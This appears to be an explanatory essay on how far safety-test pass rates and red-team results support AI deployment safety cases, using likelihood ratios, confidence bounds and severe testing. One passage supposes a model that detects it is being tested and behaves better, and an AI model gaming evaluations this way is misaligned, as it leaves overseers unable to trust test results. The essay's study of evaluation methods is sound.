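# Evidential status of statistical predictions in AI deployment safety cases

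## What a pass rate says and what a deployment decision needs

AI developers test their models before release. In one common kind of safety test, the developer sends the model a fixed list of requests that it should refuse or handle with care, and scores each answer as harmful or harmless. The pass rate is the share of requests on which the model behaved as required. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points, on requests that violate the company's usage policy. In July 2026, Anthropic again cited high harmless response rates in the system card for Claude Opus 5.

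A pass rate describes how a model did on a test. People disagree about whether it is also evidence that the model is safe enough to release, or only helps a developer take a calculated risk. The answer can depend on whether the test items are a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used.

### Safety cases

A developer who cites a pass rate in favour of release is making an argument that, written out in full, engineers call a safety case. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way and setting. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower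 fire of 2017. Under this system, the regulator sets a goal and leaves the operator to show how the plant meets it.

AI developers have taken up the idea of safety cases since 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute created its own research agenda on them.

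*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system, setting and period the case covers. The objectives define what counts as "safe enough". The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, and the arguments explain why those facts are sufficient reason to think the system meets the objectives. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

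Many safety cases break their arguments down into claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. An argument connects evidence to a claim. For example, the evidence might be that the model refused all the test requests, and the claim that it will not help a user to build a weapon. The argument has to explain why the evidence bears on the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI safety case that gives evidence, but no argument, for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

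Pass rates can be evidence for quite different arguments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes inability arguments, in which the developer claims that a system lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the developer claims that it has the skill but reliably behaves as intended. A developer making an inability argument hopes to see the model fail at dangerous tasks, while one making a trustworthiness argument hopes to see it behave well across many situations.

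Some safety engineers think AI developers rely far too heavily on testing. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with the aircraft industry, where a manufacturer tests its engines against bird strikes but does not call an aircraft safe merely because no test flight crashed. The safety case is based on design decisions made over the aircraft's whole life, and the tests are one part of it. If these engineers are right, a pass rate cannot support a safety case alone, but one can still ask how much support it provides.

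### From 520 clean answers to a release

Suppose that a developer sends a new model 520 harmful requests, takes one answer to each, and finds no harmful answer among them. The developer must now decide whether to release the model to the public as a chat assistant. The case is invented, but the number is real: 520 is the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a clean result on a set of that size can support. (A clean result is a test run in which nobody observed a failure.) Between the result and the release lie several statements, each of which goes further than the one before:

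1. The model gave no harmful answer to these 520 prompts.
2. On further prompts from the same source, its harm rate is below some small figure.
3. In real use, its harm rate is below some small figure.
4. That rate is acceptable.
5. The developer should release the model.

The harm rate here is the probability that one use of the system, under a stated scoring rule, produces the harm in question.

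Even the reported result of a test depends on how the testers judge harm and what they count. A stricter judge, whether a person or a program, will find more harm in the same answers. The result also depends on whether the testers count prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can't work out from the published count what share of responses was harmful, which matters because users receive responses.

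Generalizing from the 520 prompts to further prompts of the same kind is a statistical inference. *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announcement of the statistical guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of test questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions without the data showing whether they differ on the wider population.

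If the harm rate on the source is *p*, and each answer is harmful with probability *p* regardless of the other answers, then the probability of a clean result, 520 harmless answers in a row, is (1 − *p*)^520. This equals 5% when *p* is 0.57%, or about one in 174, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate. A model with a higher harm rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

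This figure is useful but easy to read too much into. It does not mean that the harm rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. It also does not show that the rate is close to zero. By Kaur's figures, a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still produce a clean result on this test 59% of the time.

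### Random sampling and independence

The calculation assumed two things about the prompts, which can be illustrated with a truckload of apples. A buyer wants to know how much of the load is rotten but can inspect only 520 apples. If the buyer picks them by lottery, so that every apple has the same chance of selection, they are a random sample. The sample may still differ from the load by chance, but the buyer can calculate how often that will happen and by how much. If the buyer takes the apples from the top layer instead, that calculation no longer applies, because the top may be better or worse than the rest, and the buyer can't find out which by inspecting more of the top.

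The items must also be independent, meaning that the result on one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Apples from the same bag tend to rot together, so a buyer learns less from checking ten apples from one bag than from checking one from each of ten bags.

Test prompts also come in groups of similar items. If the developer's 520 prompts are 52 basic requests in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the developer has only 52 independent observations. The same formula then gives an upper bound of about 5.6%, ten times as high. This is the extreme case. Real rewordings produce only partly similar answers, so the correct bound would lie between the two.

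The test items must also be independent of the model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out the usual assumptions behind using a model's average error on test items to infer its expected error on unseen data. The inference assumes that the items are a sample from a fixed but unknown distribution and that the developer did not, for example, train the model on them. A model trained on the 520 prompts may refuse those but few others.

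The phrase "further prompts from the same source" has a definite meaning only if the prompts were drawn at random from an actual source. If the developer has a pool of 50,000 harmful requests and uses a random number generator to pick 520, the bound of 0.57% applies to the pool. If a team wrote the 520 prompts itself, there is no pool, and any claim about which prompts the bound covers needs an argument. The example here leaves open how the developer obtained the prompts because the interpretation of the bound depends on it.

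### What statistics cannot supply

Even a perfect random sample from the pool would support conclusions only about the pool. The test distribution is the set of probabilities with which different kinds of case appear in a test, and the deployment distribution is the equivalent for real use. To predict behaviour in deployment from test results, the developer needs a linking assumption, a premise that connects the model's behaviour on the two distributions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. One can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. Real tasks do not come from the set, so the score predicts performance on them only if the questions are a good proxy for the tasks.

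Without such a premise, the clean result sets no limit on the harm rate in use. Kaur argues this with a hypothetical case in which all the harm comes from a kind of request that hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The test will almost certainly come out clean, even though the model will almost always do harm in use. Real mismatches are less extreme, but they are common. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 on harmful requests only in English, so a conclusion about users who write in Hindi needs a premise about how refusals carry over between languages. Results can also vary with how people reach the model. According to the card for Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where standing safety instructions accompany each conversation, than through the programming interface without those instructions. So a linking assumption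 that is reasonable for one product may be false for another built on the same model.

Even if the harm rate in use is below 0.57%, whether that is acceptable is a value judgement that no test result can settle. If users send a million such requests a month, a rate of 0.57% means about 5,700 harmful answers. That might be tolerable if the harm is a rude joke, but it would be indefensible if the harm is working instructions for a nerve agent. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a period of deployment, and they recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. Buhl and colleagues sketch a far stricter limit, under which a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is unacceptable.

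Each of these limits is the probability of a catastrophe within a stated period, whereas a pass rate is a share of answers. To compare them, the developer has to know how many requests will arrive and how often a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe, and the 520 prompts contain no information about either. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use proxy objectives, which measure something related to risk instead of the risk itself. That is workable, but it adds another premise that needs an argument.

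The decision to release a model also depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or to delay a safe one. Kaur describes a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. A regulator who considers it ten times worse would allow release at 1 to 10. The two could agree on every fact about the model and still decide differently.

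### Belief, risk and uncertainty

In the plainest sense, evidence is an observation that gives reason to believe a claim. Wet pavements in the morning are evidence that it rained overnight. Philosophers and statisticians add different requirements, but they agree that evidence supports belief and that anyone with good enough evidence for a claim may assert it.

A person can also act sensibly without asserting what will happen. A woman who hears that the chance of rain is 10% may leave her umbrella at home after weighing that chance against the nuisance of carrying it. She is not claiming that the day will be dry, so rain would not prove her wrong. She is acting under risk, which means choosing by known or assumed probabilities and losses. Acting under uncertainty means choosing when the probabilities are unknown or known only within bounds. For example, a hiker at an unmarked fork, with no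 map and nobody to ask, has to pick a path without any useful frequencies from past hikers.

The developer with 520 clean answers could be deciding under uncertainty or under risk. By itself, the bound of 0.57% gives only a range of harm rates for the source, which leaves the developer deciding under uncertainty. If the developer adds a linking assumption and a view of how likely it was, before the test, that the model was unsafe, the result is a probability to weigh against the losses, and the decision becomes one under risk. Whether the developer may go further and tell a regulator that the tests have shown the model to be safe enough is disputed.

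Some hold that a pass rate can help show that a model is safe, and that a likelihood ratio measures how much it helps by comparing how probable a clean result is if the model is acceptable with how probable it is if the model is unsafe. Others hold that a statistical prediction only ever justifies acting under risk, so a developer may reasonably act on the pass rate but gains no grounds for asserting that the model is safe. A third group draws on validity theory, the study of what a test score entitles the tester to conclude, and holds that a pass rate becomes evidence only once someone has argued for the assumptions that connect it to the claim that the model is safe.

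## The view that a pass rate is evidence of measurable strength

A smoke alarm illustrates the idea that a likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. If the alarm nearly always sounds when there is smoke, its silence is a good reason to think nothing is burning. But if the battery is flat, the alarm would be silent either way, so its silence isn't evidence.

On this view, a result is evidence if it shifts the odds between "unsafe" and "acceptable", and one can calculate the size of the shift. A pass rate can be evidence that a model is safe without proving it, just as a smoke alarm's silence can be evidence that there is no fire.

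### The law of likelihood

Statisticians often talk about evidence but have never agreed on a definition, as *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) points out. The philosopher Ian Hacking made one of the best-known proposals, which he named the law of likelihood, in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). Under this law, data support one hypothesis better than a rival if the data would be more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival. Because the law only compares hypotheses, it can justify saying that a test result supports "acceptable" better than "unsafe", but not simply that the result supports "acceptable". Hacking offered the law as a conjecture to be judged by its consequences.

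In *Statistical Evidence* (1997), the statistician Richard Royall measured the strength of the support by the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. He distinguished three questions that are easy to confuse: what an observation shows about one hypothesis against another, what to believe after seeing it, and what to do. The likelihood ratio answers only the first question.

Royall illustrated the difference with a deck of cards. Someone shuffles the deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of that card is 1 in 52 if the deck is ordinary, and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. The card therefore supports the trick deck over the ordinary one by a factor of 52. Most people would still believe the deck is ordinary, because trick decks of that kind are very rare. Royall saw no conflict, since evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis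 without making it probable.

Bayes' rule connects the evidence to the belief:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by the probability of that result if the model is acceptable. A ratio below 1 is therefore evidence that the model is acceptable.

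This rule is probably the best argument for the view, because the test result enters the calculation only through the likelihood ratio. Two people may disagree about a model before the test, but if they agree on how probable the result was under each hypothesis, they must multiply their odds by the same factor. People who dislike Bayesian statistics can use the ratio too. Hacking rejected Bayes' own theory as a foundation for statistical inference, though he considered the modern subjective version consistent in principle with his account.

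Some safety engineers have taken up the same idea. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that evidence for a claim must also distinguish the claim from its negation. In their example, a team wants to show that its test oracle, the means by which it judges test outcomes, is sound. Its evidence is that the oracle did well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, the oracle could have done just as well on that version without being sound for the new one, so the evidence has no weight.

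Bloomfield and Rushby trace this way of weighing evidence to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War. Good used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which lets people add independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds.

### What 520 clean answers are worth

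The developer with 520 clean answers can calculate a likelihood ratio. Let *p_u* be the harm rate of an unsafe model and *p_s* the harm rate of an acceptable one. If the answers are independent, the unsafe model produces *n* clean answers in a row with probability (1 − *p_u*)^*n* and the acceptable model with probability (1 − *p_s*)^*n*. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

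likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p_u*) / (1 − *p_s*)]^*n*

Suppose an unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. The unsafe model would answer 520 prompts without doing any harm about 0.5% of the time, and the acceptable model about 7.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.073, so the acceptable model is about 14 times as likely to produce this result. A developer who began with even odds should now think there is about a 7% chance that the model is unsafe.

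If the harm rates were ten times lower, at 0.1% and 0.05%, the unsafe model would produce a clean result 59% of the time and the acceptable model 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 0.77, and a developer who began with even odds should still think there is a 44% chance that the model is unsafe. The clean result is almost no evidence here because both models usually pass. Kaur calculates that a clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence at the higher harm rates and 0.375 bits at the lower ones.

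The same reasoning works for pass rates below 100%. Each harmful answer roughly doubles the ratio in these examples, because the unsafe model is twice as likely to give one:

| Harmful answers among 520 | Likelihood ratio, 1% against 0.5% | Likelihood ratio, 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 12 |

At the higher harm rates, even a result with three harmful answers favours "acceptable", since a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five on average. At the lower rates, one harmful answer is enough to favour "unsafe", and it is stronger evidence than a clean result. For a test of this size and a factor of two between the harm rates, Kaur calculates that a clean result becomes stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the unsafe rate exceeds about 0.13%. Kaur uses this to argue against critics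 who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, but accepts that for very rare harms a clean result on any affordable test provides almost no evidence.

A developer can do these calculations before running a test to find out whether it is too small to change the odds that the model is unsafe by much. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5% of the time, 138 clean answers halve those odds and 458 cut them to a tenth.

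The same 520 prompts are much less useful for comparing two models, because chance affects both results. Kaur estimates that if two models have harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a test of this size has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, the developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These numbers, like the 0.57% bound, assume that the prompts are independent random draws from their source. Kaur's paper is also a preprint. Its harm rates, 1% of prompts for unsafe models and 0.5% for acceptable ones, are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, and nobody has measured them. The ratio of 0.073 would describe the clean result's strength as evidence if those were the right rates to compare.

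### Upper bounds and the rule of three

A developer who doesn't want to name two harm rates can instead report an upper confidence bound, such as the 0.57% for 520 clean answers. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the general formula *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*), where *p* is the bound and *n* is the number of answers, all of them clean. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = α, where α, usually 5%, is the probability of a clean result if the true harm rate equals the bound.

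A shortcut called the rule of three approximates the 95% bound as 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here 3/520 is 0.58%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

The 95% describes the method that produced the bound. If many developers each tested a model on a fresh random sample and calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than their model's true harm rate. Confidence interval theory does not give the probability that the interval a particular developer obtained contains the true rate, as Morey and colleagues explain in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*.

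The bound has a simple interpretation in terms of likelihood. A model that never does harm would always produce a clean result, and a model with a harm rate of 0.57% would do so 5% of the time. The clean result therefore favours a harm rate of zero over any rate above the bound by at least 20 to 1. It does little to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because both are well below the bound.

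An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The new one had caused none in 167 patients, which gives an upper bound of 1.8%. An agent as safe as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the record is no sign that the new agent is worse. A hospital that compared 1.8% with 0.15% would nonetheless reject the new agent as twelve times as dangerous.

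Using the upper bound out of caution can make a decision less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negative results and no earlier positives. The probability that she had the disorder was about 2% using the upper bound for the test's false positive rate, and about 5% using Winkler and colleagues' best estimate. The upper bound overstated the test's error rate and so understated the child's risk. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing a decision on honest estimates with their full uncertainty, and applying caution when making the decision rather than when estimating.

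### Separating unsafe models from acceptable ones

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, changing their approach as they go rather than following a fixed list of prompts. Testers often summarize the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. Kaur argues that one can't tell from this rate how much evidence a failed attack provides, because that depends on how often the attack would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against an acceptable one.

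A red-team campaign might elicit harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it elicits none, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A developer would need about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed list of prompts to get equally strong evidence, if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and acceptable models 0.05%.

Another campaign might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its scoring counts harmless answers as harmful. A failure of this campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Five independent failures would bring the ratio down to 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one failure of the campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. A success gives a ratio of 0.9/0.85, or 1.06, which is almost no evidence either. Both campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe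 models, so anyone who looked only at that rate would think them equally good. The rates are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe any real campaign.

If a tester sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, the whole campaign should count as one trial. For a second, independent trial, a different tester would have to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

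Testers need a positive control to find out how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models. A laboratory that tests urine for a drug also tests a sample to which it has added the drug. If that sample comes back negative, the test isn't working, and the other negative results aren't evidence that the drug is absent. AI testers can do the same by running the campaign on a model they know has the dangerous capability and recording how often the campaign succeeds. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a campaign failed because the model was safe or because the campaign was weak.

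How often a campaign succeeds against acceptable models is harder to measure, because testers need a model they already know to be acceptable. If they can only show that this rate is below some limit, they can use the limit in the calculation, which will understate the evidence from a failed campaign. The calculation will overstate that evidence if the new model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, because the campaign will then be less effective against it than against the positive control.

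Evaluators can use the likelihood account to weigh the result of a red-team campaign, even though the campaign is not a random sample. This is an advantage, since many other safety tests are not random samples either. But someone has to estimate the two success rates, and those estimates can be much less certain than the calculation that uses them.

### How much evidence is enough

The likelihood ratio doesn't determine whether the developer should release the model. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* contrasts the evidential approach to statistics with a decision approach, which aims to minimize expected losses. It notes that the two often, but not always, lead to similar results. Kaur connects the two approaches with a rule for how strong the evidence must be.

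Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model, measured in units of the cost of delaying an acceptable one. The expected loss from releasing is then the probability that the model is unsafe times *L*. The expected loss from delaying is the probability that it is acceptable times 1. Releasing is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. Those odds equal the odds before the test, *O*, times the likelihood ratio, so the developer should release when:

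likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*)

Suppose the two regulators, who consider an unsafe release ten times and a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, both begin with even odds. Because their losses differ, the more lenient regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.1 or lower to allow the release, and the stricter one needs 0.01 or lower. Comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the developer's 520 clean answers give both regulators a ratio of 0.073. The lenient regulator should allow the release, and the strict one should ask for a longer test, since it would take 915 clean answers to reach 0.01.

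The odds before the test matter in the same way. If the strict regulator had started with odds of 1 to 10, perhaps because the developer's previous model was very similar and had a good record, a ratio of 0.1 would be enough, and the 520 answers would satisfy her.

This rule is easy to apply when a single test result is the only uncertain part of the argument, but most safety cases have many uncertain parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the Assurance 2.0 method to a small piece of a safety case, an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. The argument had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each one, assuming the components were independent and all necessary. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such high confidence, especially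 about future events, but found that trying to estimate confidence could improve a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numerical values in most cases and prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high. So even engineers who accept the likelihood account of evidence don't expect to put a reliable number on every step of a safety case. Numbers are easiest to defend for a test with many similar, independent trials.

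### Who chooses the hypotheses and the prior odds

One objection is that the assessor chooses the numbers that determine the strength of the evidence. Suppose everyone agrees to call a model with a harm rate of 1% unsafe. If the developer compares it with an acceptable model whose harm rate is 0.9%, 520 clean answers give a likelihood ratio of 0.59. If the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073. If the acceptable model never does harm, the ratio is 0.005. The model and the test are the same in all three cases, so a developer can make the evidence look stronger by choosing a lower acceptable rate.

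The philosopher Deborah Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) rejects the whole account. One concern is that a hypothesis invented after the fact can always fit the data perfectly. For example, after someone draws the ace of diamonds, one can propose that the deck contains only that card. When testing finds no harm, the hypothesis that fits perfectly is that the model never does harm.

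Defenders can reply that the choice should depend on the claim and be made before the test. A developer who argues that a model is unable to produce some harmful output should compare "able" with "unable", and one who argues that it rarely does so should compare two harm rates. Kaur recommends that developers register in advance the harm rates they want to detect and their decision criteria.

A public authority could set the harm rates instead of the developer. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability, and that a separate statistical test then check whether the system meets it. The idea comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. The proposal uses upper bounds, which require the authority to set only one limit, while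 a likelihood ratio requires two harm rates. The authority could presumably set both rates as well.

Fixing the comparison in advance also limits how often the evidence can mislead. If the model is unsafe, the probability of getting a likelihood ratio of 1/20 or lower is at most 1/20. This is because every result that gives such a ratio is at least 20 times less probable if the model is unsafe than if it is acceptable. The total probability of these results can't exceed 1 if the model is acceptable, so it can't exceed 1/20 if the model is unsafe. This guarantee is lost if the developer picks the hypotheses after seeing the result.

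The developer can publish the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own prior odds, so that they can judge the test without agreeing with the developer about how safe the model seemed beforehand. It also helps to report the prior probability of an unsafe model above which a reader should oppose the release. Without a test, the regulator who considers an unsafe release ten times worse than a delay should allow release only if she thinks there is at most a 9% chance that the model is unsafe. After 520 clean answers, with harm rates of 1% for an unsafe model and 0.5% for a safe one, she should allow it even if she initially put that chance as high as 58%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the limit rises only from 9% to 11%.

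This reply depends on people agreeing about how probable the result is under each hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists as wanting to judge evidence only by completely objective likelihoods. A test that uses a fixed list of independent, randomly drawn prompts comes close to having such likelihoods, because the harm rate determines the probability of a clean result. The likelihoods for a red-team campaign may be less objective, since two experts could reasonably give different estimates of how often it would succeed against an unsafe model.

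Even with random prompts, it is hard to say what "unsafe" and "acceptable" mean. Mayo notes that Royall generally restricts his account to simple hypotheses, those that give each result a definite probability. "The harm rate is 1%" is simple, but a regulator is more likely to care whether the rate is 1% or higher, which covers many possible rates. This isn't a problem for a clean result if the unsafe and acceptable groups are well apart. Models with harm rates above 1% are even less likely to pass than a model at 1%, and models below 0.5% are even more likely to pass than a model at 0.5%, so the evidence is at least as strong as the ratio of 0.073 suggests.

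Suppose instead that the regulator calls every model with a harm rate above 0.5% unsafe. A model just above that line is almost as likely to pass as one just below it, so a clean result no longer has a guaranteed strength. Its strength depends on what the person interpreting it believed about the harm rate before the test. For the same result, someone who thought every rate from 0 to 1% was equally likely should use a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, while someone who was already sure the rate was between 0.4% and 0.6% should use about 0.59.

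## The view that statistical predictions only justify acting under risk

An insurance company that covers 100,000 houses may know from its records that about 300 of them will burn down in a year. That is enough information to set a premium, but not to tell a particular owner whether her house will burn down.

On one view, statistical predictions only ever justify acting under risk. A developer whose model passes a safety test may have a good reason to release it, because a policy of releasing models that pass such tests has good results often enough. But on this view the developer has no grounds for asserting that this particular model is safe. The arguments for the view mostly predate AI safety testing and come from disputes about statistical tests, industrial quality control and proof in court.

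### Rules that are seldom wrong

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson were inclined to think that no test based on probability could by itself provide "any valuable evidence" that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They suggested looking instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run.

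A developer might adopt the rule of releasing a model only if it answers 520 randomly drawn prompts without doing any harm. Such a rule can lead to two mistakes, releasing an unsafe model or delaying an acceptable one. Suppose again that an unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. How often each mistake happens depends on how many harmful answers the rule allows:

| Harmful answers allowed among 520 | Unsafe models released | Acceptable models delayed |
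|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 93% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 73% |
| 2 | 11% | 48% |
| 3 | 24% | 26% |

The strictest rule almost never allows the release of an unsafe model, but it delays nearly all the acceptable ones. Neyman and Pearson compared this kind of choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Mathematicians can work out how to control the risks of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, but not which error is worse.

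The percentages describe the rule, not any particular model. Suppose a careless developer builds only unsafe models. Under the strictest rule, it will release about one in 186 of them, and every model it releases will be unsafe. A careful developer that builds only acceptable models will never release an unsafe one. The rule has the same error rates in both cases, so those rates alone don't determine how likely a released model is to be unsafe.

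Neyman and Pearson accepted that some tests give certainty. For example, drawing a black ball from a bag proves that the bag contained one. Similarly, one harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but no number of harmless answers proves that it can't.

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, went further and called the phrase "inductive reasoning" a misnomer. He thought that in the last stage of research, scientists imagine hypotheses that might explain what they see, deduce what each hypothesis would lead them to expect, and then decide how to act. He counted only the deduction as reasoning. He considered the decision an act of will, and he called adjusting one's actions to one's observations "inductive behavior".

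Neyman took an example from a textbook by Ronald Fisher. Fisher had looked at whether the proportions of four coat types in mice depended on how breeders had crossed the parents. The proportions differed so much that chance alone would produce such differences less than 1% of the time, and Fisher concluded that they weren't due to chance. Neyman pointed out that this doesn't follow, because chance would still occasionally produce them. In Neyman's view, Fisher had taken a "calculated risk" by deciding to act as if the differences were real, for example when designing later experiments.

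A developer who goes from 520 clean answers to "the harm rate is below 1%" does the same thing. A model with a harm rate of 1% could have passed by luck. On Neyman's account, the developer has decided to treat the model as one that rarely does harm, and whether that is a good policy depends on what the developer wants. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, wrote that mathematicians can deduce the rule that brings the most success, but that the definition of success is subjective and lies outside mathematics.

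### Fisher's objection and Mayo's alternative

Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, objected to this account of his work, complaining that Neyman and others had reinterpreted scientific tests as "some kind of acceptance procedure". In such a procedure, a factory inspects a few items from each delivery of parts and either keeps the delivery or sends it back. The deliveries are real, similar ones keep arriving, and the factory can work out what a mistake costs. Fisher thought that in scientific research, by contrast, the population an experiment supposedly samples exists only in the statistician's imagination, nobody can foresee the consequences of a mistaken conclusion, and the scientist wants to learn something about the case at hand.

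Releasing an AI model has something in common with both. As in the factory, someone must decide, and mistakes have consequences. But a developer releases only a few models a year, each different from the last, so there is hardly a long run over which errors could average out. A defender of Neyman can reply that the long run need not consist of similar models. It could include every test a regulator will ever rely on, and a regulator who always uses rules with low error rates will seldom be wrong. But a low error rate is little reassurance if one of the rare errors is a catastrophe.

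Deborah Mayo rejects both the law of likelihood and the idea that a test is only a rule of behaviour. Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson never saw the tests as mere routines for accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, keep the error rates but use them to judge how thoroughly a test has probed a claim. On their account, data are good evidence for a claim if it passes a severe test, which means that the result agrees with the claim and that the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

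Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who scores very high on a difficult exam. Someone who thinks in terms of rules would say that crediting such students with mastery is rarely a mistake in the long run. Mayo and Spanos say that the score is evidence about this student, because she would be very unlikely to score so high without having mastered most of the material.

One can apply their test to the 520 clean answers by asking how often the developer would have seen at least one harmful answer if the claim were false and the harm rate were right at the limit:

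| Claim about the source of the prompts | Chance of at least one harmful answer if the rate were at the limit |
|---|---|
| Harm rate below 1% | 99.5% |
| Harm rate below 0.57% | 95% |
| Harm rate below 0.5% | 93% |
| Harm rate below 0.1% | 41% |

The test has probed the first claim severely and the last one poorly. Mayo and Spanos say such figures measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. They use the same arithmetic as an upper confidence bound, but to justify a conclusion about this model and not just a policy for models in general.

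I find no good answer to this on Neyman's side as far as the source of the prompts is concerned.

 

The reply is much weaker for real use, because a test is severe only if it could have exposed the fault. If a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in Hindi, a test in English won't reveal the fault, however long it is. The developer's 520 prompts may therefore severely test whether the harm rate is below 1% on this pool while barely testing whether it is below 1% in use.

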